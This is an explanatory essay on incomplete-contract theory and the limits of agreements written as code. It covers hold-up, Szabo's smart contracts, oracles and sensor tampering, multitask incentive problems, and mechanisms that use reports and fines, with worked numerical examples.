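# Incomplete contracts and the limits of agreements written as code

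## Incomplete contracts, hold-up and contracts written as code

A contract is a set of promises between two or more parties that someone, usually a court, can enforce. It is incomplete when its terms do not specify what should happen in some situation that matters to the parties, or specify the wrong thing. Most economists accept that real contracts are incomplete. The economic theory of incomplete contracts studies who decides when the contract does not specify what to do, which investments people refuse to make because they fear how that party will decide, and why one firm buys another instead of signing an agreement with it.

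Since the 1990s, computer scientists and lawyers have separately pursued the idea of writing an agreement's terms as a program that carries them out. If the program already holds the money and pays it out when a condition is met, the debtor has no chance to default. How much of contracting can work this way depends largely on why contracts have gaps.

### Why contracts have gaps

*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), the published version of Hart's Nobel lecture in economics, starts with complete contracts, in which the parties have written down everything that can ever happen. One party may still know things the other does not, or shirk unobserved, but the contract covers every event. Hart observed that actual contracts are "poorly worded, ambiguous, and leave out important things".

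That is a description more than a definition, and Tirole complained in *Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that the literature had no clear definition. He wrote that, in practice, economists take the contracts that rational parties could sign, given what each of them knows, and rule some out by assumption. He also pointed out that a short contract need not be incomplete, since a simple agreement can deliver the outcome the parties wanted.

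A long contract can still be incomplete. American governments sign elaborate contracts with private prison companies, covering food, hygiene, health care, work, education and recreation. In a 1997 paper with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, Hart argued that these contracts still leave open two very important things, the guards' use of force and the quality of the people hired. A company can therefore save money by hiring unqualified guards without breaking any term.

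Economists usually give one or more of three reasons for such gaps, and Tirole set them out side by side:

- **Unforeseen events.** The parties cannot define in advance what may happen or what actions will be open to them later.
- **The cost of writing.** The parties could foresee the possibilities, but there are so many that describing them all would cost more than it is worth.
- **The cost of enforcing.** A court has to understand the terms and verify the events and actions they refer to, and sometimes it cannot do so at a reasonable price, or at all.

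Research contracts face several of these problems at once. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the background paper to the prize they shared, gives the example of a company that pays a researcher to develop a new technology. To pay for performance, the company would have to specify the invention beforehand and prove its quality afterwards. It cannot specify the invention, because the researcher's job is to find out what it should be, and it may be unable to prove to anyone else how good the result is.

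### Hold-up

The theory grew out of informal work on why firms exist alongside markets. Ronald Coase asked that question in 1937, and his answer stressed an employer's authority to tell an employee what to do. From the 1970s on, Oliver Williamson stressed a danger in market dealing. As Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) summarises him, an investment that is worth much less in any other use weakens the investor's position in later bargaining, so the investor may make it only inside a single firm. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian made a related argument in 1978.

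Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart began working on the problem in Chicago in the summer of 1983. By Hart's account, they first thought, like Coase, that authority distinguished a firm from a contract. But a buyer who may order any quantity at prices agreed in advance also has authority over the quantity, and the buyer and seller are still separate firms. They then noticed that they had been assuming complete contracts. If a contract has gaps, someone must have the right to decide the matters it doesn't cover. Grossman and Hart called this the residual control right, and proposed that owning an asset means holding this right over it. They built a formal model on the idea in a 1986 paper, and Hart and John Moore extended it in 1990 to many assets and many workers.

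Hart's example is a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has many possible impurities and the contract does not cover them all. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver it. The two sides can renegotiate, but the plant has no good alternative supplier, so the mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal. Economists call it hold-up when one side uses the other's sunk investment to force a better price.

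Even if the plant's managers do not foresee the trouble with ash, they can foresee that the mine will be able to take advantage of their dependence on it in some way. To avoid this, they may build the plant at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport every year. Or they may buy the mine, which gives them the right to decide what kind of coal it produces. But a mine manager who becomes an employee has less reason to look for better ways of running the mine, because she needs the new owner's permission to try them and the owner can demand part of the gain in return.

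In a smaller, numerical example, a supplier makes a unit that is worth 10 to one customer. The supplier can adapt it to that customer's needs at a cost of 8, which raises its value to the customer to 22. Nobody else would pay anything for either version, and the example ignores the cost of the basic unit. Adapting the unit adds 12 in value at a cost of 8, a net gain of 4, so two parties who could trust each other would want it done.

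Suppose instead that no term covers the adaptation and the two sides settle the price after the work is done. The supplier has spent 8 and cannot recover it. The customer knows the unit is worthless elsewhere, so it offers a price close to zero. The supplier accepts because that is still better than keeping the unit, and loses about 8. A supplier who expects this offer does not make the adaptation, so the gain of 4 is lost even though both sides know about it and neither has made a mistake.

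The customer does not have to be so ruthless. If the two always split the value of the unit equally, the adapted unit sells for 11 and leaves the supplier with 3 after costs, while the basic unit sells for 5 and costs nothing extra. The supplier still does not adapt. In general, if the supplier's bargaining position secures a share *s* of whatever the unit is worth, adapting pays only when

22*s* − 8 > 10*s*, that is, when *s* > 2/3.

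The supplier pays the whole cost of 8 but receives only the fraction *s* of the extra 12. Economists call this spending a relationship-specific investment because it is worth more inside one deal than outside it.

In principle, a contract can solve this problem by adding a premium to the price of an adapted unit. Any premium between 8 and 12 leaves both sides better off. Hart makes the same point about the power plant. If a contract can require the plant to be built next to the mine, the mine's owner can pay for that in advance and the distortion goes away. The problem remains for anything the contract cannot specify, such as whether the plant installs a boiler suited to this mine's coal. Similarly, the premium for an adapted unit works only if the parties can define "adapted" and someone with power over the payment can establish that the unit was adapted. It is not enough for the customer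 to know this, because the customer gains by denying it.

### Szabo's vending machine

The idea of putting that power in a machine goes back to the computer scientist Nick Szabo, whose short note *Smart Contracts* (1994) defined a smart contract as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract". In a longer essay, also titled *Smart Contracts* (1996), he wrote that he called such contracts smart because they do more than paper ones, and that "no use of artificial intelligence is implied".

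Szabo's model was the vending machine. A customer puts in coins, and a simple mechanism releases the product and the change. Neither side extends credit to the other, and neither needs a lawyer. The coins are kept in a lockbox, which is safe as long as breaking it open costs more than the money inside. Szabo wanted to build many kinds of clauses into hardware and software in the same way, so that breach would be expensive, though not necessarily impossible, for whoever commits it. He added that breach could be made prohibitively expensive "if desired".

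Szabo's *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks* works through a harder example, a car bought on credit. An electronic lock that admits only the owner stops thieves, but it also stops the bank from repossessing the car. The designer therefore adds a back door for the bank that opens only after the borrower has missed payments for a certain time and closes permanently with the last payment. Szabo noted that the system would also need exceptions for hardship and operating conditions, since it would be "rude" to disable the car while it was doing 75 on the freeway.

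If nobody thinks of the freeway before writing the program, the lock works exactly as written and stops the car at speed. Szabo remarked in the same essay that protocols, unlike most real-world contracts, "must be unambiguous and complete". Complete here means that the computer always has a next step to take. In the economists' sense, a contract is complete only if that step is also the right one for the parties. A person who finds a gap in a written contract can stop and ask, but a program running into a case its author overlooked usually carries on with whatever instruction happens to apply, so the parties' oversight becomes a wrong term in their contract.

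Code does help with another of the three causes of incompleteness, the cost of writing down every possibility. Szabo pointed out in 1994 that computers had made it cheap to build very complicated payment schedules into standard contracts and to trade them. Drafting costs are much lower where the parties can foresee the possibilities and express them as numbers.

Szabo's proposals needed somewhere to run that neither party controlled, which blockchains later provided. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single computer can quietly alter past entries. Gans (2019), in *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts*, describes how Bitcoin, the first well-known example, carries out a payment. The payer announces the transfer and proves control of the coins with a private key, the network checks that the payer owns them and has not already promised them to someone else, and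 the next block of the ledger records the new owner. Agreement and performance thus happen in one process. With a source of weather data, one could easily add a condition, such as making the payment only if it rains in a certain place next Thursday. Ethereum generalized this by running programs of any kind. Its co-founder Vitalik Buterin described a smart contract in 2014, according to Libertarianism.org's encyclopedia entry *Smart Contracts*, as "essentially an automated agent that lives on the Ethereum network".

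By then, the phrase "smart contract" covered programs that had little to do with contracts. "Code-enforced contract" is a narrower and safer term for an agreement written as a program that transfers assets automatically when its conditions are met. If the program runs on a blockchain, the agreement is usually called a smart contract.

### The program and the legal agreement

A program that moves assets and an agreement that binds people are different things, and one can exist without the other. In *Smart Contract Templates*, a paper written with banks in mind, Clack and Bakshi (2016) adopt a distinction from the writer Josh Stark. Smart contract code is software that performs certain actions and may have no legal agreement behind it. A smart legal contract is a legal agreement that software can perform at least in part. Gans similarly defines the smart contract as the code for execution,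 and the parties may have a separate, legally binding contract underlying it.

Clack and Bakshi also divide the legal agreement itself into operational parts, which the parties want to automate, and non-operational parts, which they cannot or do not want to automate. The operational parts are typically precise actions, such as paying a given sum on a given date. The non-operational parts largely govern what happens when something goes wrong, and may well take up most of the document. Clack and Bakshi favour a design in which legal prose and standard code sit side by side, joined by a list of named values (a date, a rate, an amount) that the code reads from the prose. A court can then consult the prose if there is a dispute.

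Some developers want to replace court enforcement with a network that executes the code in a way nobody can stop or tamper with. Clack and Bakshi give three reasons against this. First, banks routinely vary agreements after signing, for example by letting a client defer interest or take a payment holiday, and unstoppable code permits only the variations somebody programmed in advance. Second, a network can enforce only what it controls, which excludes most of the physical world. Third, fully automatic payment requires the parties to lock up collateral that they could otherwise use elsewhere. Some traders would gladly accept the cost of locking up collateral in exchange for certainty, but the first two problems limit what the code can do however much the parties spend. These are the gaps that incomplete-contract theorists describe, in another setting.

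### Contracts without courts or trust

The strong claim for code is that it removes the need for both courts and trust. In *Smart Contracts* (2026), the legal scholar Amir Bushansky calls smart contracts a "holy grail" of reliable dealing in digital commerce, because they execute both sides of an exchange at once, "free from interpersonal trust and judicial enforcement". He draws on Joshua Fairfield, who presented automation in 2014 as an answer to the problem of trust online, and on Kevin Werbach and Nicolas Cornell, who wrote in 2017 that algorithmic mechanisms on a blockchain "replace judicial enforcement".

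Szabo had made more modest claims for smart contracts. In a 1994 note, he proposed using them to "minimize the need for trusted intermediaries" and to lower the costs of enforcement and arbitration. In 1996 he wrote that good design could reduce but not eliminate the need for after-the-fact remedies such as courts, and he expected many smart contracts to involve an arbitrator.

In online trade, one side usually performs first and risks getting nothing in return. The merchant may ship the goods and never be paid, or the consumer may pay and never receive them. Bushansky argues that an exchange in which both transfers happen together, or neither does, removes this risk. The argument is sound where a program controls both assets, such as two digital tokens. But Bushansky also lists exhaustive advance planning and precise, quantifiable terms among the characteristics of contracts written as code,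 and the parties to an incomplete contract lack both. Simultaneous exchange also comes too late for the supplier in the small case above, who has to spend 8 before there is anything to exchange.

The parties could instead fix the price early and lock the money in a program, an arrangement Gans calls the simplest smart contract. Suppose the customer deposits 10 for an adapted unit. If the program works as intended, the supplier earns 2 after costs of 8, and the customer gets a unit worth 22 for 10. Both do better than if they traded the basic unit for almost nothing. But the program needs a signal to release the money. If the signal is the carrier's electronic record of delivery, the supplier can ship the basic unit, save the 8 and still collect the 10, so a customer who expects this will not sign. If the signal is the customer's own confirmation, and the deposit goes back when none arrives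 by a deadline, the customer can hold up the supplier again by withholding confirmation until the supplier agrees to return most of the money.

The program secures the money in both versions, but it doesn't have the information that was supposed to determine the payment. Other agreements are much easier to write as code. Hart cites a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of venture capital contracts, many of which give the investor control of the board if the firm's earnings or net worth fall below a stated figure. The trigger is a number from the accounts and the consequence is a transfer of votes. A programmer could easily code both, provided the accounts are honest.

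The strong claim therefore has to be tested one obligation at a time, and the test must cover more than whether the program can move money. The program must be able to detect whether the event that triggers the duty has occurred. Its instructions must express what the party then owes, including in cases that nobody foresaw at signing. Its response to performance or breach must also be what the parties would want in the circumstances, which may be a payment, a smaller payment, a delay or nothing at all.

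## Facts the parties can see, facts a court can check, and facts code can read

The supplier and the customer both know whether the adapted unit works, but whoever controls the money may not. A fact is observable if both parties know it. It is verifiable if somebody can prove it to an outside enforcer, such as a court. It is machine-readable if a program can obtain it as data and test it, for example by comparing a number with a limit. A fact can have any one of these properties without the other two.

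### Knowing, proving and reading

Suppose a company hires a consultant to prepare its managers for a difficult negotiation. The company and the consultant both know that he made little effort. He reused old slides and asked almost nothing about the managers' counterparts in the negotiation. But the slides exist, the meetings took place, and the hours on the invoice are correct. A judge would have trouble finding a breach, and a program could check only the invoice and the calendar. The quality of the work is therefore observable to the parties, but not verifiable in court or readable by code.

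Data that a program can test may also be wrong. In April 2026, a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle Airport near Paris recorded a sudden jump in temperature. An anonymous trader on Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events, had staked $119 on Paris passing 64 degrees Fahrenheit (about 18 °C) that day, and made a profit of $21,398. According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), no other station in the area recorded the spike, and local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. Weather watchers suggested that someone had heated the sensor with a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. The police were still investigating, and nobody had proved tampering.

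Polymarket settled the bets using the reading of one instrument, though the bettors may have thought they were betting on the weather. A program written to pay on any reading above 64 degrees would pay even if the reading were false. Polymarket has since switched to a device at another Paris airport, Le Bourget, so the bets still depend on a single site. If the rule had used the median reading from several stations, the spike would not have affected the result.

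A court can check whether somebody heated the thermometer. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reported that technicians from the French weather service examined the sensor's data and inspected the station before the service filed a complaint with the airport police. A judge can hear from those technicians, compare the readings with those of nearby stations and question the trader. A program cannot get the answer until people have done this work and entered the result.

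A court can also establish facts that one of the parties never knew, for instance by ordering a transport company to hand over its repair records. A shipping container's log may contain a temperature entry that neither party has looked at and that the transport company could have edited. That entry is machine-readable, but it is not observable, and it is weak evidence in court.

Evidence can also settle part of a question. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2023) gives the example of a government that must decide whether to allow a building project, shrink it or scrap it, depending on whether the threat to the environment is low, medium or high. The developer and an environmental organisation both know that the threat is medium. The developer has a study that rules out a low threat, but it wants the government to believe that the threat is low, so it doesn't want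 to produce the study. The organisation wants the government to believe that the threat is high, and nobody has evidence that rules this out. But the example assumes that both sides could prove a high threat if there were one, so the government can take the organisation's lack of proof as a sign that the threat is not high. Only the developer, with its study, can settle whether the threat is low or medium.

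### The cost of checking and the cost of proving

In Gans's model, observability and verifiability are matters of cost. Alice and Bob each owe the other something, and performing costs Alice cA and Bob cB. A party who does not perform avoids this cost, and the other party gets nothing from them. Bob can pay a monitoring cost of m to check whether Alice performed, and can then challenge her. To answer the challenge, Alice has to produce, at a cost of z, hard evidence that exists only if she performed. If she has none, she pays Bob damages of d. Alice can check on Bob in the same way.

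The cost of monitoring, m, is lower when a fact is easier to observe, and the cost of proving performance, z, is lower when the fact is easier to verify. If z is higher than the damages, d, Alice would rather pay the damages than prove that she performed. She then gains nothing by performing, so the contract fails however cheap monitoring is.

Suppose instead that performance costs each side 5, proof costs 1 and damages are 11. If Bob always checked, Alice would perform, because performing and proving it would cost her 6, which is less than the 11 she would owe in damages. But if Alice always performed, Bob would stop checking, because each check would waste m, and Alice would then have no reason to perform. So in equilibrium, Bob checks some of the time and Alice performs most of the time.

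Let *p* be the probability that Bob checks. Performing costs Alice 5 plus an average of *p* for proof, while not performing costs her an average of 11*p*. She is willing to perform if 5 + *p* is no more than 11*p*, so Bob has to check at least half the time. In general, *p* must be at least cA/(d − z).

If a check costs 2, checking half the time costs Bob 1 on average, and Alice's checks on Bob cost another 1. Performance costs 10 for the two of them, so the deal must be worth more than 12 in total. Gans's general condition is

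total value > (cA + cB) × (d − z + m) / (d − z).

If the cost of a check falls from 2 to 1, the threshold falls from 12 to 11. Deals worth between 11 and 12 become possible.

Gans's condition leaves out the loss when a party fails to perform, and the cost of proof when someone challenges a party who did perform. Bob has a reason to check only if Alice sometimes fails to perform. If she fails with probability *q*, a check brings Bob 11*q* in damages on average and costs him 2, so *q* has to be 2/11, or about 18%. Each failure destroys the value of one side's performance, although it saves the cost of performing.

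Damages cancel out in the total, because one party pays them to the other. If V is the value of the deal when both sides perform, the deal is worth making when

(9/11) × (V − 10 − 1) > 2,

where 9/11 is the chance that a party performs, 10 is the cost of performance, 1 is the average cost of proof for two parties who perform, and 2 is the average cost of monitoring. The threshold is therefore about 13.4 and not 12. With a monitoring cost of 1, the failure rate falls to 1/11 and the threshold to 12.1, compared with 11 in Gans's condition. Cheaper monitoring is thus worth slightly more than the original condition implies, because it also reduces the number of failures.

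Higher damages would help too. With damages of 101 and a monitoring cost of 2, Bob needs to check only 5% of the time, and Alice fails to perform about 2% of the time. But a party who performs and then loses the receipt would owe 101.

Gans expected blockchains to lower m, since people can easily check a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. He found nothing in the technology that lowers z by itself. Digital records may even raise z, because they are often easier to fabricate than other evidence.

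It also matters who holds the evidence. Suppose Bob performs, but only Alice has the document that proves it, and a program will take money from her as soon as she submits it. Alice will not submit it. For the payment to work, Bob needs proof that he performed, or Alice needs proof that he did not. The customer's confirmation was a poor trigger for releasing the deposit on the adapted unit because it left the evidence with the person who had to pay.

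### Sensors and automatic payment

Code-enforced contracts often rely on new sensors, which makes it easy to credit the code with gains that come from the sensors. In *Smart Contracts, IoT Sensors, and Efficiency*, Bakos and Halaburda (2020) separated the two effects in a model of a shipper transporting fruit. The carrier can refrigerate the fruit, which costs more but keeps it in better condition. On delivery, neither the shipper nor a court can tell whether the carrier did so. A court can establish only that the fruit arrived and whether the shipper paid.

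Suppose refrigerated fruit is worth 20 to the shipper and costs the carrier 8 to transport, while unrefrigerated fruit is worth 12 and costs 5. Refrigeration is better because it yields a gain of 12 instead of 7. But without a sensor, the price has to be the same in both cases, so the carrier leaves the cooling off and saves 3.

The carrier also has to worry about getting paid. A lawsuit costs it a fixed amount even if it wins, so it will sue over an unpaid bill only if the price is at least that high. If suing costs more than the fruit is worth, the two cannot agree on any price that the carrier would go to court to collect, and they do not trade. The total gain to the two sides, before the cost of any technology, is then:

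| Carrier's cost of suing | Neither technology | Automatic payment only | Sensor only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| 15 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| 25 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 12 |

If a court accepts a sensor's readings, the parties can set one price for refrigerated fruit and another for unrefrigerated fruit. Both sides prefer refrigeration if the premium for it is more than the extra cost of 3 and less than the extra value of 8. Refrigeration raises the gain from 7 to 12, and a paper contract is enough to achieve this as long as the carrier can afford to sue.

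Automatic payment on delivery prevents the shipper from refusing to pay. The carrier no longer needs to threaten a lawsuit, so the two can trade even when suing costs 15 or 25. But without a sensor, the fruit travels unrefrigerated. When suing costs 25, they need both the sensor and automatic payment to gain 12.

When suing costs 10, automatic payment adds nothing to the total, but the shipper may still want it. Suppose the carrier bargains weakly and can claim only a tenth of the gain. Without automation or a sensor, the shipper has to offer at least 10, because the carrier would not sue over less. With automation, the price falls to 5.7, which is the carrier's cost of 5 plus a tenth of the gain of 7. The shipper would therefore pay up to 4.3 for a program that only moves money from the carrier to the shipper.

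The same carrier may object to a sensor. If the sensor comes without automation, the price stays at 10 and the carrier's profit falls from 5 to 2, because it must pay for refrigeration. The total gain still rises from 7 to 12.

Bakos and Halaburda make a similar point about Szabo's car loan. Most of its value arguably comes from locating the car and disabling it remotely, which a bank could do without a smart contract. Their model leaves out some benefits of automation, such as speed. They mention TradeLens, a shipping platform from Maersk and IBM that could order replacement fruit as soon as a container became too warm, without waiting for an inspection on delivery. They also assume that the parties can trust the sensor and that courts always decide fairly. After the Paris bets, trusting the sensor looks optimistic wherever someone can reach it and profit from changing its reading.

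### Paying for a measurable proxy

Even an accurate temperature log is only a proxy for what the shipper wants, which is fruit in good condition. Fruit can stay cold and still arrive damaged because workers dropped the crates or stacked them badly. If the carrier's pay depends on temperature alone, the carrier has a reason to spend time and money on cooling at the expense of careful handling.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a general theory of this problem. They asked why home renovation contracts rarely reward the builder for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do. They argued that commercial work is more standardised, so the buyer can monitor its quality. A homeowner cannot easily measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and a bonus for speed would draw the builder's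 effort away from them. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledged another possible explanation, that homeowners often change the design along the way, which would make a deadline meaningless.

In their model of the home builder, a fixed payment is better than any bonus for speed, even if the builder does not mind risk. This result assumes that the builder does a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, that effort spent on one task leaves less for the other, and that a job done without any attention to the unmeasured qualities is worthless. The last assumption is extreme, but a weaker version of the result holds without it.

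Suppose an extra unit of effort on cooling is worth 10 to the shipper, and every such unit leads the carrier to put 0.6 units less into careful handling, which no sensor records. If a unit of careful handling is also worth 10, the extra cooling brings the shipper a net benefit of

10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4.

When risk plays no role, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula sets the bonus equal to this net benefit. A program that paid 10 for each unit of cooling would get the shipper too much cooling and too little care. If careful handling is worth 20 a unit, the net benefit is 10 − 12 = −2, and the shipper does best to pay no bonus for cooling, even if the thermometer is perfectly accurate. If work on cooling also improves handling, for instance because workers who inspect the cooling unit straighten the crates while they are there, the best bonus is higher than 10.

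The background paper from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes field evidence for this shift in effort. When researchers introduced a per-piece bonus in Chinese factories, output rose and quality fell. In another experiment, teachers whose pay depended on test scores spent more time preparing students for the tests, but there was little evidence that they taught the subject more or better. Some people also falsify the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her students answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating.

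Better sensors can make a falsified reading less likely, but they do not remove the incentive to neglect whatever they don't measure. One remedy Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest is to divide the work, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. The shipper could pay the carrier according to the temperature log and pay a separate firm a flat fee to load the crates. A program could make both payments, but it still could not check whether the loaders had been careful.

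### Which conditions a program can use

A program on a blockchain can directly check anything the blockchain records, such as whether a deposit has arrived, which account controls a token, whether someone has signed with a particular key, or whether a deadline has passed. For a token transfer, the record is the event, so the two cannot differ. A signature is less conclusive because it shows that someone used the key, but not who used it or whether they were forced to.

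Most commercial conditions concern events outside the program, such as a delivery, a temperature, a company's earnings or an arbitrator's decision. The program receives information about these only through a data feed, usually called an oracle, and is only as reliable as the source of that data. Szabo's test for the vending machine's lockbox applies here too, so faking a report should cost more than the money it releases. The Paris case would fail this test if the suspicions are right, because a hairdryer was enough to win more than $21,000.

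Gans suggested that machine learning could use sensor data and other digital evidence to estimate the probability that a party performed, and release the payment if it is high enough. This might cost so little that the parties could use it for every obligation, not only in disputes. But the estimate would still depend on data that one party may be able to influence.

When an outside report is wrong, the injured party may still need a court. Frankenreiter (2019), in *The Limits of Smart Contracts*, argues that contract law remains relevant to most transactions, even those structured entirely as smart contracts. Code has limited power to create and enforce obligations if the legal system tries to block them. This limit matters most for duties to act outside the blockchain, but it also affects other duties that depend on facts the blockchain does not record.

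A program cannot use a condition that nobody can report reliably. If no sensor recorded the temperature and the fruit shows no sign of how it travelled, only the carrier knows whether the cooling was on, and the carrier has a reason to say it was, in order to be paid. A consultant and a client may both know whether the work was half-hearted, but the consultant gains by calling it good and the client gains by calling it bad. Their reports are useful to a program only if the contract makes lying worse for them than telling the truth, for instance through fines.

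## Turning private knowledge into proof by reports and fines

In the 1970s and 1980s, economists worked out how a contract could use facts that both parties know but cannot prove, such as the quality of the consultant's work. Under such a contract, the parties report what happened, their payments depend on their answers, and fines make lying unprofitable. Economists call this set of questions, moves and payments a mechanism. A court or a program needs only the answers to enforce it. If mechanisms work as intended, a contract can depend on a fact that both parties observe even if it is not verifiable, and much of the theory of incomplete contracts loses its starting assumption.

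### Asking both sides at once

In the simplest mechanism, both parties answer the same question at the same time. Holden and Malani (2019), in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, illustrate it with an invented deal in which Apple buys phone glass from Corning. The glass is worth either 40 or 32 to Apple, and both companies know which. Each reports a value. If the reports match, the contract treats that value as true. If they differ, each company pays a large fine to a third party.

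Suppose the glass is worth 40. If Apple reports 40, Corning does best to report 40 too, because that avoids the fine, and the same holds for Apple. Telling the truth is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing only its own report. But if Apple reports 32, Corning does best to report 32 as well, so lying together is also an equilibrium. If the price depends on the reported value, Apple prefers the lie, and Corning has to match it if it is convinced Apple will report 32.

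A bigger fine does not help, because it punishes disagreement whether or not anyone has lied. Eric Maskin showed in 1977 that the problem remains however the fines are set. Suppose a good is worth either 14 or 10 to a buyer, and the parties want the price to equal the value. When the good is worth 10, some pair of reports must lead to a sale at 10, with neither side able to gain by changing its report. If the good is worth 14 instead, buying it for 10 is at least as attractive to the buyer as before, compared with any alternative, so the buyer still has no reason to change its report. Neither does the seller, who cares only about money. The same reports are therefore still an equilibrium, and the seller receives 10 for a good worth 14.

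### Announcement, challenge and test offer

In 1988, John Moore and Rafael Repullo found a way around this by having the parties move in turn. Maskin and Jean Tirole later used the idea to challenge the foundations of incomplete-contract theory. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, work through an example with the same values of 14 and 10, in which the good costs the seller nothing to make:

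1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". If he announces "high", he pays 14 and the game ends.
2. If he announces "low", the seller can let it stand, in which case he pays 10, or she can challenge him.
3. If she challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and may then buy the good for 6. If he accepts this test offer, the seller receives both the 6 and his fine. If he refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, a third party keeps both fines, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

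We can predict what happens by working backward from the end. By the time the buyer considers the test offer, he has lost his fine whatever he does, so the first two rows below leave it out.

| After the buyer announces "low" | Good worth 14 (a lie) | Good worth 10 (the truth) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer accepts the test offer | 14 − 6 = 8 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Buyer refuses it | 14 / 2 = 7 | 10 / 2 = 5 |
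| Seller's result if she challenges | 6 + 9 = 15 | −9 |
| Seller's result if she does not | 10 | 10 |

Only a buyer who lied accepts the offer, so the seller gains by challenging a lie and loses by challenging the truth. A buyer with a good worth 14 can expect 14 − 9 − 6 = −1 from lying and 0 from paying the full 14, so he tells the truth. If the good is worth 10, announcing "high" would cost him 4, so he tells the truth then too, and nobody pays a fine. This is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each party's choice is best at every point in the game, including points they never reach.

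Aghion and colleagues calculate the seller's result from a false challenge as −4, because they add half the value of the good. In their set-up, however, she cares only about money, so the result is −9. Both figures are well below 10.

The test price must lie between half the low value and half the high value, here between 5 and 7, so that only a liar accepts it. With a test price of 6, the fine must be more than 8, or lying would be profitable.

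An appendix by Holden and Malani applies the same game to Apple and Corning, with a fine of 30 and a test price of 22. If Apple refuses the offer, the two companies bargain over the glass. Suppose the glass already exists and they would split its value equally. If the glass is worth 40 and Apple had lied, Apple would gain 18 by accepting the offer and 20 by refusing it. Apple would therefore refuse, and Corning would be fined even though its challenge was justified. A test price between 16 and 20 fixes the problem. The original price of 22 would work if Corning still had to spend 10 on making the glass.

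### A trade enforced from deposits

Gans adapted the mechanism to international trade, where a seller may ship an inferior product and a buyer may falsely complain about a good one. His version also fits the supplier who can spend 8 to adapt a unit, raising its value to the customer from 10 to 22. Suppose the price of an adapted unit is 20, and a program holds deposits from both sides.

When the unit arrives, the customer announces whether it is adapted. If he says yes, the supplier receives 20. If he says no and the supplier does not challenge him, the unit goes back and she pays him 3 in compensation. If she does challenge him, he pays her a fine of 9 and chooses between keeping the unit for 12 and returning it for 3 in compensation. If he returns it, she also pays 18 to a third party.

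Suppose the unit is adapted. The customer gains 2 by saying so. He would gain 3 from a false complaint that went unchallenged, so under an ordinary right of return he would be tempted to lie. But if the supplier challenges him, he does best to keep the unit for 12, and after the fine he is left with 22 − 12 − 9 = 1. The supplier will challenge, because she then receives 21 instead of losing 3, so the customer does better to tell the truth.

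If the unit is basic, the customer complains and returns it, because it is not worth 12 to him. If the supplier challenged the complaint, she would lose 12 instead of 3. She therefore earns 20 − 8 = 12 by adapting the unit and loses 3 by shipping the basic one. The investment that hold-up prevented is now profitable, even though no outsider ever learns whether the unit was adapted.

In Gans's notation, the good and inferior products are worth V and v, the price is P, the test price is p, the compensation is f and the buyer's fine is F. His conditions are

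V > p + f > v, P < p + F and F > f.

His proof has two slips. He writes the seller's payoff after a failed challenge as f − F, but under his rules it is −F − f. He also assumes that an honest buyer's gain, V − P, is more than f. The conditions do not guarantee this, and in the case above the gain is 2 and the compensation is 3. His result still holds because the threat of a challenge deters the lie.

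The program mainly helps by collecting the fines. Holden and Malani point out that courts often refuse to enforce penalties larger than the harm done. A program can take such penalties from money the parties have already locked up. Their larger claim is that a blockchain also commits the parties to leaving the fines in place. But the customer may have to pay 12 plus a fine of 9, and the supplier may lose 12, so together they would need deposits totaling 33 to trade a unit worth 22. The program also depends on a record of whether a returned unit arrived, and a carrier's record would look the same if the box held scrap.

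### Cancelled fines and slight doubts

The argument for these mechanisms has three premises: the parties cannot cancel the fines, they share exact knowledge of the value, and each cares only about their own money.

The first premise matters because the fines can hurt both sides at once. Take the good worth 14 again, and suppose the buyer has lied, the seller has challenged him and he refuses the test offer. With the fines and the coin toss, he expects −2 and she expects −9. If they tore up the contract before anyone paid, they could trade the good and share its full value of 14. Together they would be 25 better off, and splitting that gain equally would give the buyer 10.5 and the seller 3.5. A buyer who expects such a deal will refuse the test offer, since accepting it leaves him with −1. The seller then gets only 3.5 by challenging but 10 by keeping quiet, so she keeps quiet and the lie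 succeeds.

Gans considered renegotiation infeasible in his trade example because verification costs too much. But two parties can agree to cancel a fine without proving anything about the quality of the goods.

The second premise requires common knowledge, meaning that both parties know the value, both know that the other knows it, and so on. Aghion and colleagues instead assumed that each party has a slightly unreliable impression of the value. Suppose high and low values are equally likely, the seller's impression is wrong about 1% of the time, and the buyer's is wrong once in 10,000 cases. Suppose also that the seller believes the buyer always tells the truth. If he announces "low" when her own impression is "high", she will trust his announcement over her impression, and in their model she should be about 99.5% sure that the value is low. She does not challenge him, because an honest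 buyer would refuse the test offer and she would pay the fine. But a buyer who expects this can announce "low" when he knows the value is high.

Truth-telling therefore cannot be an equilibrium, however small the doubts become. Even if the players randomise, no equilibrium of this example brings the chance of a lie close to zero as the doubts shrink. With a slightly different pattern of errors, the game also has an equilibrium in which the buyer always announces "low" and the seller never challenges him. Aghion and colleagues proved more generally that if simultaneous reports cannot implement a pricing rule for the reason Maskin identified, any mechanism with successive moves will also have a bad equilibrium under some arbitrarily small doubt.

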